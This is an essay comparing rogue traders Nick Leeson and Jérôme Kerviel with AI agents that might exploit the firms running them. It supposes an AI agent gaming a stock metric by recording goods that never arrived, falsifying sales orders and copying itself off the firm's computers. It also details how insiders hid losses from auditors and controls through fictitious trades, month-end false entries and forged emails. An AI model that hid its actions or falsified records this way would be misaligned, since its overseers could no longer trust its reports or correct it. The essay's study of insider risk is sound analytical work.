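# Rogue traders and long-running internal frauds as a comparison for AI systems that exploit the firms that run them

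## What the comparison is and the terms it needs

A rogue trader is an employee of a bank or trading firm who takes positions beyond his authority and hides them from his employer. The best known are Nick Leeson, whose losses in Singapore destroyed Barings in 1995, and Jérôme Kerviel, whose concealed positions came to light at Société Générale in 2008. Embezzlers, who steal money or property that an employer has entrusted to them, also work from inside, usually on a smaller scale. Rogue traders and embezzlers both use their employer's money, systems and reputation, and some continue for years. Firms have begun to give AI systems accounts, budgets and permission to act, and these cases may show how such a system could work against the firm that runs it and what would expose it.

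Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, made an earlier comparison with three Iberian conquests. He argued that they show a small force can occasionally take over large parts of the world with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168. These cases answer an objection, set out in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that an AI system would need godlike abilities to prevail against everyone else because it would probably first appear in a laboratory with few resources and little money.

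The conquerors did have support from home, though. They arrived with soldiers, ships and guns, and Spain and Portugal sent more. How much this mattered is open to dispute. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as "more or less completed without support from home", and Cortés was acting illegally. A Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, and he defeated it and enlisted the survivors. But Kokotajlo also writes that Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, had more support from home, and that Cortés and Pizarro may have owed their first audiences to their claim to represent a large state. The conquerors also controlled whatever they had brought with them, and no official in Spain could disable Cortés's cannon.

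An AI system that turned against the firm running it would start with little of its own. The firm owns the computers, accounts and passwords the system uses, and the firm's staff can switch it off. The system's position would be close to that of an employee who uses the employer's resources for purposes the employer never approved.

### The claim in four parts

Two terms make the claim easier to state. The host institution is the organisation whose money, systems and reputation someone uses for ends it has not approved. The insider is the person or AI system to which the host has itself given access and authority. The comparison then runs as follows:

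1. The host admits the insider, so there is no wall to climb.
2. The insider works with the host's money, equipment and connections and needs few of its own.
3. The host's trust protects the insider. In practice this means all the checks that staff would apply to a stranger and leave out for a colleague.
4. Discovery costs the insider everything, so the insider has to stay hidden for as long as the activity lasts.

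The least speculative part of the comparison is that organisations give AI systems access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines insider risk by two elements, authorised access and a damaging action. The memorandum concerns national security and reports that the US Department of War has already deployed AI models on classified networks. Access, as the memorandum uses the term, can include a "special understanding" of an organisation, which might cover knowing where its procedures are weak.

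The claim about discovery would be more accurate if it said only that discovery usually ends the insider's access to the host's resources. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about fraud by employees, managers and owners. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026*, employers dismissed 68% of the culprits and left 4% unpunished; among owners and executives the figures were 52% and 12%. Of the victim organisations, 56% recovered nothing, so many culprits had presumably kept or spent what they took. A thief with money in another bank can survive losing access to the host, but an AI system whose only computers belong to the host would have nothing left unless it had first copied itself elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues list preliminary forms of such self-copying among research findings on AI models.

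### AI agents and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools and accounts with little step-by-step direction. For example, an agent told to keep a warehouse stocked, with access to the firm's email account and ordering system, can read a supplier's message, place the order and update the stock records itself. A chatbot would only draft a reply to the supplier for a person to send. In an essay reprinted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Q McCallum compares agents with rogue traders because both act for a parent business and have room to operate independently. McCallum expects firms rushing to deploy agents to give them more leeway than the work requires, in many more industries than investment banking.

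Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend, whether or not it acts with malice or awareness. Suppose the warehouse agent's developers trained it by scoring how rarely the stock records showed an empty shelf. It might learn to order goods earlier, but it might also learn to record goods that never arrived, which would raise the score without keeping the shelves stocked.

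A plain mistake, such as ordering 1,000 boxes when the warehouse needed 100, is not exploitation, although it can cost the firm as much. Insider-risk rules for people cover both, since the official US definition that Pistillo and colleagues quote includes harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". The difference matters for detection because a system with an unintended goal may alter the records that would reveal what it has done, whereas a careless order stays in the records where anyone can find it.

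### How a futures position works, and how a trader hides one

Leeson and Kerviel did much of their damage with futures. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now. It can cover wheat, oil or a share index. With an index, one side pays the other the difference in cash between the agreed price and the index's level on that date.

A trader at Harbour Trading, an invented firm, buys ten contracts on a share index that stands at 20,000. Each contract gains or loses $10 for every point the index moves, so it represents $200,000 of shares, and the ten together represent $2 million. The exchange requires only margin, which is cash that serves as security against losses, of perhaps $10,000 a contract, or $100,000 in all. This proportion is realistic. In a worked example in *Futures Education*, from the American clearing house OCC, a deposit of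 $5,670 controls a contract worth $130,000.

The next day the index falls 2%, to 19,600. Harbour's ten contracts each lose 400 points at $10 a point, a total of $40,000, and Harbour cannot wait for the market to recover. Futures exchanges set an official price every day, take the day's losses out of the losers' accounts and pay them to the winners, so that, as CME Group's *Mark-to-Market* explains, nobody carries a loss forward. Harbour's account now holds $60,000. The *Futures Glossary* of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, says that when an account drops to a set minimum, called the maintenance margin, the trader must add enough cash to restore the initial deposit. If the minimum is $80,000, Harbour must pay in $40,000 or risk the forced sale of its contracts. If the index keeps falling until it has lost 10%, Harbour's total loss will be $200,000, twice its original deposit. The CFTC's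 *Futures Market Basics* warns that traders may have to pay more than they first invested.

Exchanges require margin because a clearing house acts as the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If Harbour failed to pay, the clearing house would still owe $40,000 to whoever had bet on a fall.

This daily payment makes a loss harder to hide. A trader can misstate the loss in the firm's books, but he cannot stop the exchange from collecting the cash, and somebody at the firm has to accept a reason for sending it. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), managers at Barings did not question the requests for cash from Leeson's subsidiary, whose funding just before the collapse was twice the group's capital.

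A good reason for sending cash is a trade that looks safe. Suppose Harbour allows its trader to do only arbitrage, which means buying on one exchange and selling the same thing on another to profit from a small gap in price. When the index falls, the contracts he sold gain what the contracts he bought lose. If he leaves out the sale, he has a directional position, a holding that gains or loses with the market because nothing offsets it. To conceal this he can enter a fictitious trade, a sale that never took place, in Harbour's books. After the fall of 400 points the figures look like this:

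| | Ten contracts bought | Ten contracts sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage, as Harbour allows it | −$40,000 | +$40,000 | $0 |
| Directional position, in the market | −$40,000 | none | −$40,000 |
| Directional position, in Harbour's books | −$40,000 | +$40,000 (fictitious) | $0 |

Anyone who compared the books with a statement from the second exchange would find the sale missing. Trading firms therefore separate the front office, whose staff make trades, from the back office, whose staff record, confirm and settle them. The general rule, called segregation of duties, is that no one may both carry out a transaction and record or check it. The Reserve Bank of Australia reports that the official inquiry into Barings called this rule "fundamental to any effective control system". Leeson controlled both offices in Singapore. A separate back office helps only if its clerks get their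 statement from the exchange and do not simply accept the trader's explanation.

### Traders, embezzlers and managers

Insiders differ in what they do with the host's money. The rogue trader risks it, and Harbour's $40,000 goes to strangers on an exchange while the trader keeps none of it. The embezzler takes money, for instance by billing the employer through a shell company for services nobody performed. The manager who falsifies the firm's accounts may leave the money where it is and lie about how much there is, by recording fake sales or leaving out debts.

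The standard definition of fraud at work fits embezzlers better than rogue traders. ACFE defines occupational fraud as the use of one's job for personal enrichment through deliberate misuse of the employer's resources. Theft falls under what ACFE calls asset misappropriation, which occurred in 90% of its 2026 cases, with a median loss of $100,000. A rogue trader's bonus or rescued career might count as enrichment, but The Herald reported that Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, saw no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally from his dealing. A firm also loses only what a thief takes, whereas it can lose more on a margin position than anyone there agreed to risk. Statistics that mostly describe theft are therefore an unreliable guide to how a rogue trader's case is likely to develop.

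Falsified accounts appeared in only 6% of ACFE's cases, with a median misstatement of $1,000,000. The actual losses are spread across many parties, and ACFE considers them extremely difficult to estimate.

Traders and embezzlers are a closer comparison for an AI agent than managers who falsify accounts, for two reasons. First, they act against the firm, whereas falsified accounts often deceive outside investors and lenders, and the firm may even profit for a while. Second, a manager who can falsify the accounts often has authority over the staff who would check them. The typical trader or embezzler works under people who could stop him if they knew, and so does an AI agent whose access someone else in the firm granted and can withdraw. If a firm put an AI system in charge of its own controls, the falsifying manager would become the better comparison.

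There is less reason to prefer the trader or the embezzler as a comparison, because they correspond to different failures. McCallum describes rogue trading as a cycle in which the trader loses money, hides the loss, places new trades to recover it and loses again. The essay then describes a hypothetical agent that creates records of sales orders nobody placed, until someone checks them against reality for an investor's inspection or a budget review. These false orders resemble fictitious trades, and no money has to leave the firm. An agent that diverted the firm's payments or computing power to its own purposes would look more like an embezzler.

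### What each kind of evidence can show

The fullest accounts of how insiders stayed hidden come from investigations after the event, because investigators can go through the records and question the people who should have noticed. The Barings inquiry asked how unauthorised trading had gone on for more than two years without detection by managers, auditors or regulators, and it could answer in detail. But inquiries follow disasters, so they don't cover traders who hid a loss, won the money back and retired. Their reports explain how the concealment worked in a known case, but not how common such cases are. Kokotajlo gave a similar caveat about the history of the conquistadors, which he thought was suggestive about AI but not proof.

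Surveys cover many cases, but in less detail. ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the single largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. Each investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. With this many cases, the survey can show patterns, such as frauds ending sooner at organisations with certain controls, although those organisations may differ from the rest in other ways that matter more. A larger limitation is that the survey leaves out undetected frauds, and ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent the "full universe" of cases. The data therefore cannot be used to calculate the detection likelihood, which is the share of all frauds that are detected. If half of all frauds were detected within a year and the other half were never detected, a survey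 of detected cases would make fraud look short-lived.

Experiments are the best way to separate causes. A researcher can give two groups of people, or several hundred runs of the same AI model, an identical job in an invented firm and change one condition, such as whether anybody reads the reports. If concealment increases by more than chance would explain, the changed condition is responsible. The weakness is that the firm and its money are made up, and the researcher has often written the temptation into the script. Even Pistillo and colleagues, who want governments to treat AI models as insider risks, grant that misaligned behaviour in controlled adversarial tests does not necessarily carry over to deployment.

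## The official inquiry into Nick Leeson at Barings

Barings, founded in 1762, was Britain's oldest merchant bank when its futures subsidiary in Singapore lost more money than the whole group had. Administrators took over on 26 February 1995. The next day the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, announced an inquiry by the Board of Banking Supervision, a committee attached to the Bank of England. Parliament received the Board's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) on 18 July, and Clarke gave the Commons three main findings that afternoon, according to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament. Nick Leeson had made the losses through unauthorised trading that he concealed, Barings had failed to notice because of weak controls and "managerial confusion", and the bank's auditors and regulators had failed to notice too.

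Two later investigations add much detail. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry, reported in October 1995. In 2003 a High Court judge in London, Mr Justice Evans-Lombe, ruled on whether the subsidiary's auditors should have caught Leeson.

### The trade Barings thought it was financing

Leeson joined Barings in London as a settlements clerk in 1989 and moved to Singapore in 1992. According to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*, an article for Singapore's National Library, Leeson passed a trading examination that June and was one of two traders when Barings' subsidiary there began dealing on SIMEX, the Singapore futures exchange, in July. A year later he became general manager, in charge of both the front office and the back office.

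Barings allowed Leeson to arbitrage between SIMEX and the Osaka futures exchange, which it called "switching". Both exchanges listed futures on the Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies. The gaps between their prices were small, so a trader needed very large positions to earn much from them. Managers in London thought the business carried little risk, because every purchase was supposed to have a matching sale.

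Leeson did not make the matching trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia found that for two and a half years he took directional positions in futures on the Nikkei and on Japanese government bonds. He also sold options, again without authority. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. The seller receives a fee, called the premium, upfront and must pay out if the market moves far enough in the buyer's favour. Leeson sold rights to buy and rights to sell at the same time, so he kept the premiums if the Nikkei stayed roughly where it was and lost heavily if it moved sharply in either direction.

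By early 1995 Leeson needed the Nikkei to rise without large swings and Japanese bond prices to fall. A sharp drop in the index would cause losses on both his futures and his options.

### How account 88888 hid the losses

Brokers keep error accounts for mistakes. If a clerk buys ten contracts when the client wanted to sell ten, the firm moves the unwanted purchase into the error account, closes the position and absorbs the loss, which is usually small. Kong writes that the subsidiary's error account, number 88888, was opened on 3 July 1992 to report the mistakes of inexperienced staff. Trades that no client had ordered could therefore appear in the account for innocent reasons.

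*Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of the court case by Maitland Chambers, a set of London barristers, gives the most exact description of how Leeson used account 88888. He booked his unauthorised trades there. At the end of a day, he also moved any position he had failed to match into the account so that the arbitrage books looked balanced. And he altered the prices of legitimate trades to make them look more profitable, booking the cost to account 88888.

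To see how the altered prices worked, suppose Leeson bought and sold a contract at 19,050, earning nothing. If he recorded the purchase in the arbitrage books at 19,000 and charged the other 50 points to account 88888, the arbitrage business would show a profit of 50 points. The matching loss would be in an account that he left out of his reports to London. The same entries hid the losses and created the profits that made his reputation. Leeson needed other people's help to make them, but those people did not necessarily have to understand what they were doing. According to The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings*, the floor brokers who carried out the large transfers between account 88888 and other Barings accounts told the Singapore inspectors that they had only followed Leeson's instructions.

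Leaving the account out of his own reports did not keep it from the auditors, who would see its balance when they examined the subsidiary's books. Leeson therefore had to bring the balance to zero on every date that mattered:

- At the end of September 1992 he got a Barings company in London to send a payment. It arrived on 1 October, and he recorded it in account 88888 as received on 30 September. He did much the same at the end of December.
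- In most months from February 1993 he had staff make false entries on the last day of the month to cancel the balance, and reverse them the next day.
- At some month-ends, and at the end of December 1993, he credited the account with premiums from selling options. The cash was real, but it came with a promise to pay out later, which the balance did not show.
- At the end of December 1994 he used an option trade that had never taken place.

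The judge held the auditors negligent for accepting the payment recorded a day early without investigating it. He did not blame them for failing to test account 88888 for open positions. He ruled that they could assume an account with a zero balance held none, and that their procedure would have caught any unauthorised trading except trading hidden by fraudulently manipulating the balance to zero. But the month-end entries worked only because people checked when Leeson expected them to, and a mid-month check would have found the deficit.

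Leeson still had to pay the exchange its margin in cash. SIMEX required brokers to collect more margin from their clients than they passed on to the exchange, and at first he used the surplus. By early 1994 it was too small to cover his losses, and he began asking London for US dollars not linked to any particular client.

London also had more information about account 88888 than the account's reputation as a secret suggests. *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* reports the inspectors' finding that the subsidiary sent Baring Securities, the group's securities company, details of margin calls on all its trades every day for the three years it traded. Clarke also told the Commons that some information about the account had been available in London and that nobody had analysed it.

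### How fast the loss grew

The hidden loss grew slowly for a long time and then very quickly.

| Date | Cumulative hidden loss |
|---|---|
| End of 1993 | more than £20 million |
| End of 1994 | £208 million |
| About 6 February 1995 | £253 million |
| 27 February 1995 | £827 million |
| After closing all positions | £927 million |

Barings' draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit before tax of £102 million, after the group had set aside another £102 million for bonuses. The accounts left out the £185 million Leeson had lost that year, so Barings had actually earned about £19 million before tax and bonuses. It was preparing to pay its staff more than five times that amount in bonuses, including £450,000 for Leeson.

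Barings might have survived if it had discovered Leeson's losses at the end of 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia puts the group's recorded capital then at about £350 million, which would have left roughly £140 million after the hidden loss. Eisenhammer (1995), in *Barings was warned twice about disaster*, reported evidence that the bank was already technically bankrupt by then. The Reserve Bank's figures do not support this, unless Barings had other losses that its accounts left out. The Singapore inspectors also thought that the group could probably have saved itself until February 1995, because the loss at the end of January was only a quarter of what it became.

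The loss quadrupled in the eight weeks after New Year. The Reserve Bank notes that a quarter of the eventual gross loss came on a single day. That is more than £200 million, about as much as Leeson had lost in the two and a half years before New Year. The Reserve Bank concludes that supervisors cannot rely on statistical returns to warn them of trading losses and must examine how a bank measures and controls its risks.

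### What let him continue

Leeson's control of both the front and back offices is the best-known failure at Barings. Clarke told the Commons that he knew of nobody in the City of London who didn't regard separating the two as elementary.

Evans-Lombe gave less weight to Leeson's control of both the front and back offices. He found that this arrangement was usual at a small Singapore broker and added very little to the risk. He was considering what an auditor should have suspected in 1992 and 1993, when the subsidiary was young and, at first, only carried out orders for other Barings companies and their clients. By 1994 Leeson was trading with the group's own money on a very large scale, so the comparison with a small broker no longer made much sense.

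Barings' internal auditors examined the subsidiary from 19 July to 1 August 1994 and reported to senior management in London that Leeson's double role exposed it to great risk. According to confidential documents prepared for the administrators and described in *Errors that let Leeson ruin bank* (Gleeson and Eisenhammer, 1995), the audit called for him to stop supervising the accounts immediately. He kept both jobs, which Kong attributed to his experience and the profits he had brought in. James Bax, the head of the Singapore office, did not accept that someone else should take over settlements until about the first week of February 1995. The auditors had identified the weakness but had not found the loss, which may have made their advice look less urgent than it was.

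It was also unclear who was responsible for supervising Leeson. Barings used a matrix structure, in which employees reported to a local manager on some matters and to a product manager elsewhere on others. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's summary, the Board considered that this made the oversight of Leeson ambiguous and, in practice, ineffective. Clarke said that nobody at Barings had accepted responsibility for Leeson's activities for the whole of 1994.

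Leeson's reported profits gave managers a reason to leave him alone. The Board's report, as quoted in the Herald, said that people within Barings perceived him as "a star performer". At one point managers acknowledged that his arbitrage produced more than 60% of the revenue of the group's derivatives business worldwide. Yet arbitrage earns little on each trade because other traders look for the same price gaps and close them, and a business that is nearly free of risk cannot easily be exceptionally profitable. The Board thought management should have treated the profits as abnormal and investigated them long before the collapse.

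The requests for cash were another clue. By the time of the collapse, London had sent £742 million, according to The Independent's account of the Board's report, or £760 million, according to the administrators' documents. Managers in London generally believed that they were lending this money to clients who wanted to trade. If so, they were apparently lending more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. The bank's credit committee never formally reviewed the loans, and nobody matched the payments against known positions. Gleeson and Eisenhammer report that the amount Barings could not match to client requests or to its own trades grew from £22 million at the end of 1993 to £306 million on 24 February 1995.

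Part of the explanation is that the permitted business looked much like the forbidden one. Genuine arbitrage between Singapore and Osaka also required enormous positions, heavy trading and large margin payments on both exchanges. The Reserve Bank calls this "camouflage". It adds that four subsidiaries took part, sometimes as clients and sometimes as in-house partners, and that senior managers in London did not seem to understand how the margin rules worked. Lord Eatwell, speaking for the opposition, told the House of Lords on 18 July that Singapore newspapers had even published monthly tables of Barings' exposure on SIMEX (Hansard, 1995). A reader who believed in the arbitrage would have taken those figures for half of a balanced position.

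This camouflage matters to the comparison with AI systems because trust in Leeson was only part of what protected him. Barings had approved a kind of business in which the same signs could indicate trouble or success. Someone else running the back office might still have accepted large cash calls as normal.

Comparing the margin the subsidiary collected from clients with the margin it deposited at the exchange would have exposed Leeson, even without any knowledge of account 88888. SIMEX required brokers to collect more than they deposited, but the subsidiary's balance sheet at the end of 1993 showed that it had deposited more than it had collected. Somebody other than the clients was supplying margin, which meant that the subsidiary was trading on its own account. The judge held that the auditors, Deloitte & Touche, should have investigated this discrepancy and the payment of 1 October 1992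 that Leeson had moved back a day, and that either inquiry would have revealed the unauthorised trading. The hidden loss was then a little over £20 million.

### The last weeks

People at Barings had begun to ask questions by autumn 1994. In October the group treasurer, Tony Hawes, was due to travel to Singapore to ask Leeson about his futures trading, but at the last minute Leeson arranged to be in London. In November the group that oversaw Leeson's business called meetings because the finance staff were not giving it detailed enough answers. Hawes suggested another visit, which did not take place, and suggested it again in January 1995. Barings also wanted to send an executive to Singapore in a combined treasury and risk role, but the executive declined to move.

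On 5 January 1995 SIMEX contacted the subsidiary about a $100 million margin shortfall in one customer account, which Eisenhammer identifies as number 88888. When the exchange got no proper explanation, its head of audit and compliance, Soo Yu Chuan, wrote on 11 January to Simon Jones, Barings' chief operating officer for securities in Asia. He said it was unacceptable that nobody could explain the shortfall while Leeson was away, and that Barings itself seemed to be financing the account's positions, which SIMEX's rules forbade. The letter gave a senior manager the account number and a nearly correct description of the problem six weeks before the collapse.

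The external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, who had taken over from Deloitte, raised a second alarm later that month. They found that $75 million was missing from the subsidiary's accounts and appeared to be owed by Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American investment firm. Leeson invented a trade with the firm and produced a doctored payment statement to support it. The auditors' concerns reached Bax in Singapore and, in London, the finance director, Geoffrey Broadhurst, and the investment bank's chief executive, Peter Norris. On 6 February Norris told the head of derivatives trading that there had been an "operational error". The risk committee heard the same explanation two days later, and on 13 February Ian Hopkins, the head of group risk control, gave it to the management committee. According to this explanation, Barings had been the intermediary in a deal between two other firms and had paid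 $75 million to the wrong one.

Rumours were also circulating outside the bank. The Herald reports that on 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, called Barings because it had heard that the bank could not meet its margin calls, but nothing of substance followed. Barings' management also assured SIMEX that the bank had enough assets to back its trades. In London, the asset and liability committee told Leeson to reduce his positions but did nothing to make sure he did.

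Leeson's hidden loss had already passed £200 million by New Year, and SIMEX had asked about account 88888 twelve days before the Kobe earthquake of 17 January, so the dates do not support some popular accounts that say the earthquake exposed him. The bank also survived the initial fall in the market after the earthquake. On 23 January the Nikkei dropped about 1,000 points, and Leeson, who had bet on a rise, bought more futures. Prices then recovered. The Reserve Bank of Australia writes that at one point in early February he had made up his losses since the start of the year, and even the less favourable figure in the table above puts him only about £45 million worse off than on 1 January. Most of the final loss came in the last two weeks of February, when all his markets moved against him together.

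The earthquake did contribute, because the fall in the Nikkei gave Leeson more to win back. He took larger positions that needed more cash, which made the requests to London harder to ignore. But someone still had to compare the subsidiary's records with one another to find out what was in account 88888, because the level of the Nikkei didn't show it.

Hawes finally reached Singapore in early February with Tony Railton, a settlements clerk from London. Hawes met SIMEX officials and assured them that Barings knew about its positions and could pay. He believed that matching positions in Osaka covered Barings' positions on SIMEX. Railton kept working on the books, could not reconcile them, and found a gap of $190 million. He spent more than a week trying to get Leeson to discuss it.

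They met on 23 February. Leeson left the meeting and, by Kong's account, said he had to visit his wife in hospital. That night the couple flew to Kuala Lumpur. His colleagues first feared that he had embezzled money and run. The next day, with Leeson no longer there to explain things, they searched the accounts and found account 88888, which Barings had failed to find in two and a half years of trading. They connected it with the gap. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the Bank of England that Barings faced ruin.

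Nobody could estimate what Barings' open positions would eventually cost, so no buyer would accept them, and the Bank of England's rescue attempt failed. The Dutch group ING then bought Barings for £1 and took on its obligations.

### The dispute over blame

When the Board's report reached Parliament, members mostly argued about how much of the blame belonged to people other than Leeson. Clarke said that a single trader had hidden his activities from the moment he arrived, and that Barings had suffered "a complete collapse of management controls". Eatwell also blamed the Bank of England. In the Lords debate of 21 July, also recorded in Hansard (1995), he said that the collapse had required a rogue trader, "a rogue management and a rogue regulatory system".

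The Board criticised the Bank of England. A British bank normally had to notify the Bank before exposing more than 25% of its capital to one party. In 1993 an official gave Barings an "informal concession" from this rule, and the Bank took almost two years to restore the limit. Without rigorous analysis, the Bank also let Barings treat its banking and securities companies as one for supervisory purposes, which in practice weakened control over the money going to Singapore. The responsible official resigned. But the Board concluded that the Bank had been entitled to rely on local regulators and on what Barings' managers told it, and the Board could not determine whether the delay over the limit had contributed to the collapse. Eatwell's claim that regulatory failure was a necessary cause therefore went further than the Board's conclusions.

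His objection to the form of the inquiry is harder to dismiss. He called the Board an internal committee of the Bank of England. *'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'*, an article on the report, makes the same complaint, noting that the Bank's governor chaired the Board. It argues that the Board passed the blame to Leeson and one senior official. The government replied that the Board's independent members had reviewed the regulators separately, with help from accountants, lawyers and derivatives experts from outside the Bank.

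The Board also worked with incomplete evidence. Legal obstacles kept it from seeing all the documents in Singapore, although Clarke wrote twice to the finance minister there. Leeson, who was in a German prison, declined to cooperate. His solicitors called the conclusions inaccurate in various respects but gave no details. As a result, the Board could not establish his motives or whether he had acted alone. Diane Abbott, a Labour MP, read out the Board's statement that it could not rule out that Leeson had acted "in concert with one or more persons", and Clarke accepted the point.

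Lim and Tan had better access to the Singapore evidence than the Bank of England did. Eisenhammer and Hellier reported that the two inspectors interviewed some 70 people and used key evidence that the Bank had not seen. The inspectors also went much further than the Bank in criticising Barings' managers. They alleged that Norris and Bax had concealed the significance of the missing $75 million and discouraged independent investigation of it. Both men denied this, but the inspectors rejected their denials. They believed senior managers could have remained ignorant of account 88888 until the end only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". The inspectors also accused the Bank of England of obstruction. Their report did not mention the role of Singapore's own central bank, so neither inquiry was entirely impartial about regulators.

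The charge of a cover-up never led to a criminal conviction. Singapore's Commercial Affairs Department investigated four men, including two of Leeson's supervisors, and dropped the cases in June 1996 for lack of sufficient grounds. British authorities barred several managers from acting as company directors. The Taipei Times (2005) reported four-year bans for Norris and Bax, with Bax banned for "very serious failures of management". Hawes, who had pressed for a visit to Singapore for months, was also banned. There is much stronger evidence of negligence than of deliberate concealment by anyone above Leeson. The difference matters because better information helps managers who have failed to look but does little for those who would prefer not to know.

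Evans-Lombe's 2003 judgment comes nearest to measuring fault. He reduced the damages that the auditors owed the Singapore subsidiary to reflect the subsidiary's share of the blame, by 50% for losses up to mid-August 1993, 60% for the rest of that year and 80% for the first four months of 1994. The auditors owed nothing for losses after April 1994, because by then Barings in London was enabling the fraud by sending the dollars and should have investigated. The percentages reflect Leeson's own wrongdoing as well as bad management, because the judge counted his wrongdoing as the subsidiary's. They rose over time, as more people had reason to ask what the money was for.

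Leeson returned to Singapore in November 1995, pleaded guilty to two charges of fraud and forgery, and received a sentence of six and a half years. He was the only person to go to prison for the collapse.

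## Société Générale's own investigation of Jérôme Kerviel

Jérôme Kerviel joined Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, in August 2000. He began in the middle office, whose staff record traders' transactions and make the first checks on them, and later became a junior trader. In January 2008 the bank discovered that he held €49 billion of futures on European share indices, more than its entire capital. Closing his positions left a net loss of €4.9 billion, and the bank had to raise new capital to absorb it.

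The most detailed account of how Kerviel did it comes from the bank. On 24 January 2008, the day the bank announced the loss, its executive committee ordered its internal inspectors to investigate. They completed their final report, Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), on 20 May. More than forty employees worked on the inquiry. According to Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), a committee of directors approved the inquiry's scope and hired the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers to review it.

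Société Générale was nevertheless investigating itself while pursuing Kerviel through the courts, and a finding that his superiors had approved of his trades would have badly damaged its case. The evidence also had gaps. The criminal investigation took priority, the inspectors could not question Kerviel's former manager because he had left the bank, and they searched e-mails and recorded calls only for the most important people and periods. Their figures are more dependable than their conclusions about who knew about the trades, because outside auditors and the French courts also accepted the total loss.

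### Kerviel's authorised business

Kerviel worked on a small desk in the Delta One unit. His main product was the turbo warrant, which lets a client bet on a share or an index while paying only part of its price. The bank finances the rest, and the warrant lapses if the price crosses a set barrier. When Kerviel sold a turbo, he was supposed to buy the underlying shares or futures, so that the bank earned a margin whichever way the market moved. From July 2007 he also bought turbos that rival banks had priced too low and sold futures to offset the risk.

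Both kinds of business paired a purchase with a sale, as in the arbitrage that Barings believed it was financing. The desk's net position at the end of the day could not exceed €125 million. Kerviel's managers let him take directional positions during the day if he closed them by the evening, although this had nothing to do with his job. He and his manager exchanged e-mails about such bets as early as November 2004.

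### Three kinds of false entry

Kerviel's large futures trades were real, and he hid them with false entries in the bank's systems. The inspectors sorted these entries into three kinds.

The most common was a fictitious trade that appeared to offset a real one, like the invented sale in Harbour Trading's books. The inspectors counted 947 of these trades. A real trade has another party who will confirm it and expect payment, so Kerviel chose types of trade that nobody would confirm soon:

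- Some had a start date weeks away. Banks normally confirm such trades only a few days before they start.
- Some named ClickOptions, a subsidiary of Société Générale, as the other party. The two companies did not send each other confirmations, and accountants compared their records only once a month.
- Some named nobody. Kerviel entered a placeholder such as "pending", which staff could legitimately use for a client who was not yet in the database, or he left the field blank. Blank fields account for 358 of the 947 trades, and the inspectors accepted that a few of those might be honest mistakes.

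Before a confirmation or payment fell due, he cancelled the trade and entered a new one.

Offsetting trades could hide an open position, but once Kerviel closed a position, he still had to hide its profit or loss. For this he used pairs of fictitious trades, of which the inspectors counted 115. In one pair he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld, a German solar-panel company, at €63 and selling the same number at €53. This created a false loss of €22.7 million, which could cancel a real gain of the same size. The pair did not appear as a position because it left no shares behind. A pair with the two prices swapped would cancel a loss.

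The inspectors' figures for one of his portfolios in early 2007 show how closely the false results followed the real ones (in millions of euros):

| Month | Result on DAX futures | Result of fictitious trades | Total reported, with minor items |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | −15.3 | +16.3 | +0.6 |
| February 2007 | +42.4 | −44.0 | +1.0 |
| March 2007 | −29.9 | +29.3 | +1.4 |

The DAX is an index of large German companies. Anyone who read only the last column would have seen a trader making a modest, slowly rising profit.

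The third kind of entry was a provision, a manual correction to the value that the bank's software calculated for a trader's positions. Trading assistants used provisions to correct small errors, usually a few hundred thousand euros at most, in the software's models, but the system also let traders enter them. The inspectors found at least nine that Kerviel had used to conceal his earnings. The largest, on 10 January 2008, removed €1.49 billion. Kerviel knew that the bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he cancelled them before then. Leeson, by contrast, had needed his false entries at the end of the month, because that was when people looked at his account.

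When colleagues asked Kerviel for evidence, he forged it. The inspectors identified seven false e-mails that he had forwarded to support his explanations, and found no trace in the bank's e-mail archive that he had received the originals.

### How the hidden position grew

Kerviel's first significant directional position, in July 2005, was about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz. His manager noticed the position and reprimanded him, but did not notice the fictitious trades he used to conceal it. In 2006 Kerviel also began to take hidden positions in DAX futures, but his hidden positions stayed fairly small until early 2007, when he started selling index futures on a very large scale. Selling futures creates a short position, which gains if the index falls, and buying them creates a long position, which gains if it rises.

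| Date | Main hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | about €10 million in shares |
| August 2006 | about €140 million in shares |
| 24 January 2007 | €850 million short in index futures |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion short |
| 30 June 2007 | €28 billion short |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion short |
| 31 December 2007 | none in index futures |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion long |

Kerviel closed his first large short position in August 2007 and the second in November and December. By then he had made a profit of about €1.5 billion, which he hid from the bank through the end of the year. Leeson, by contrast, had a loss to hide at the end of every year.

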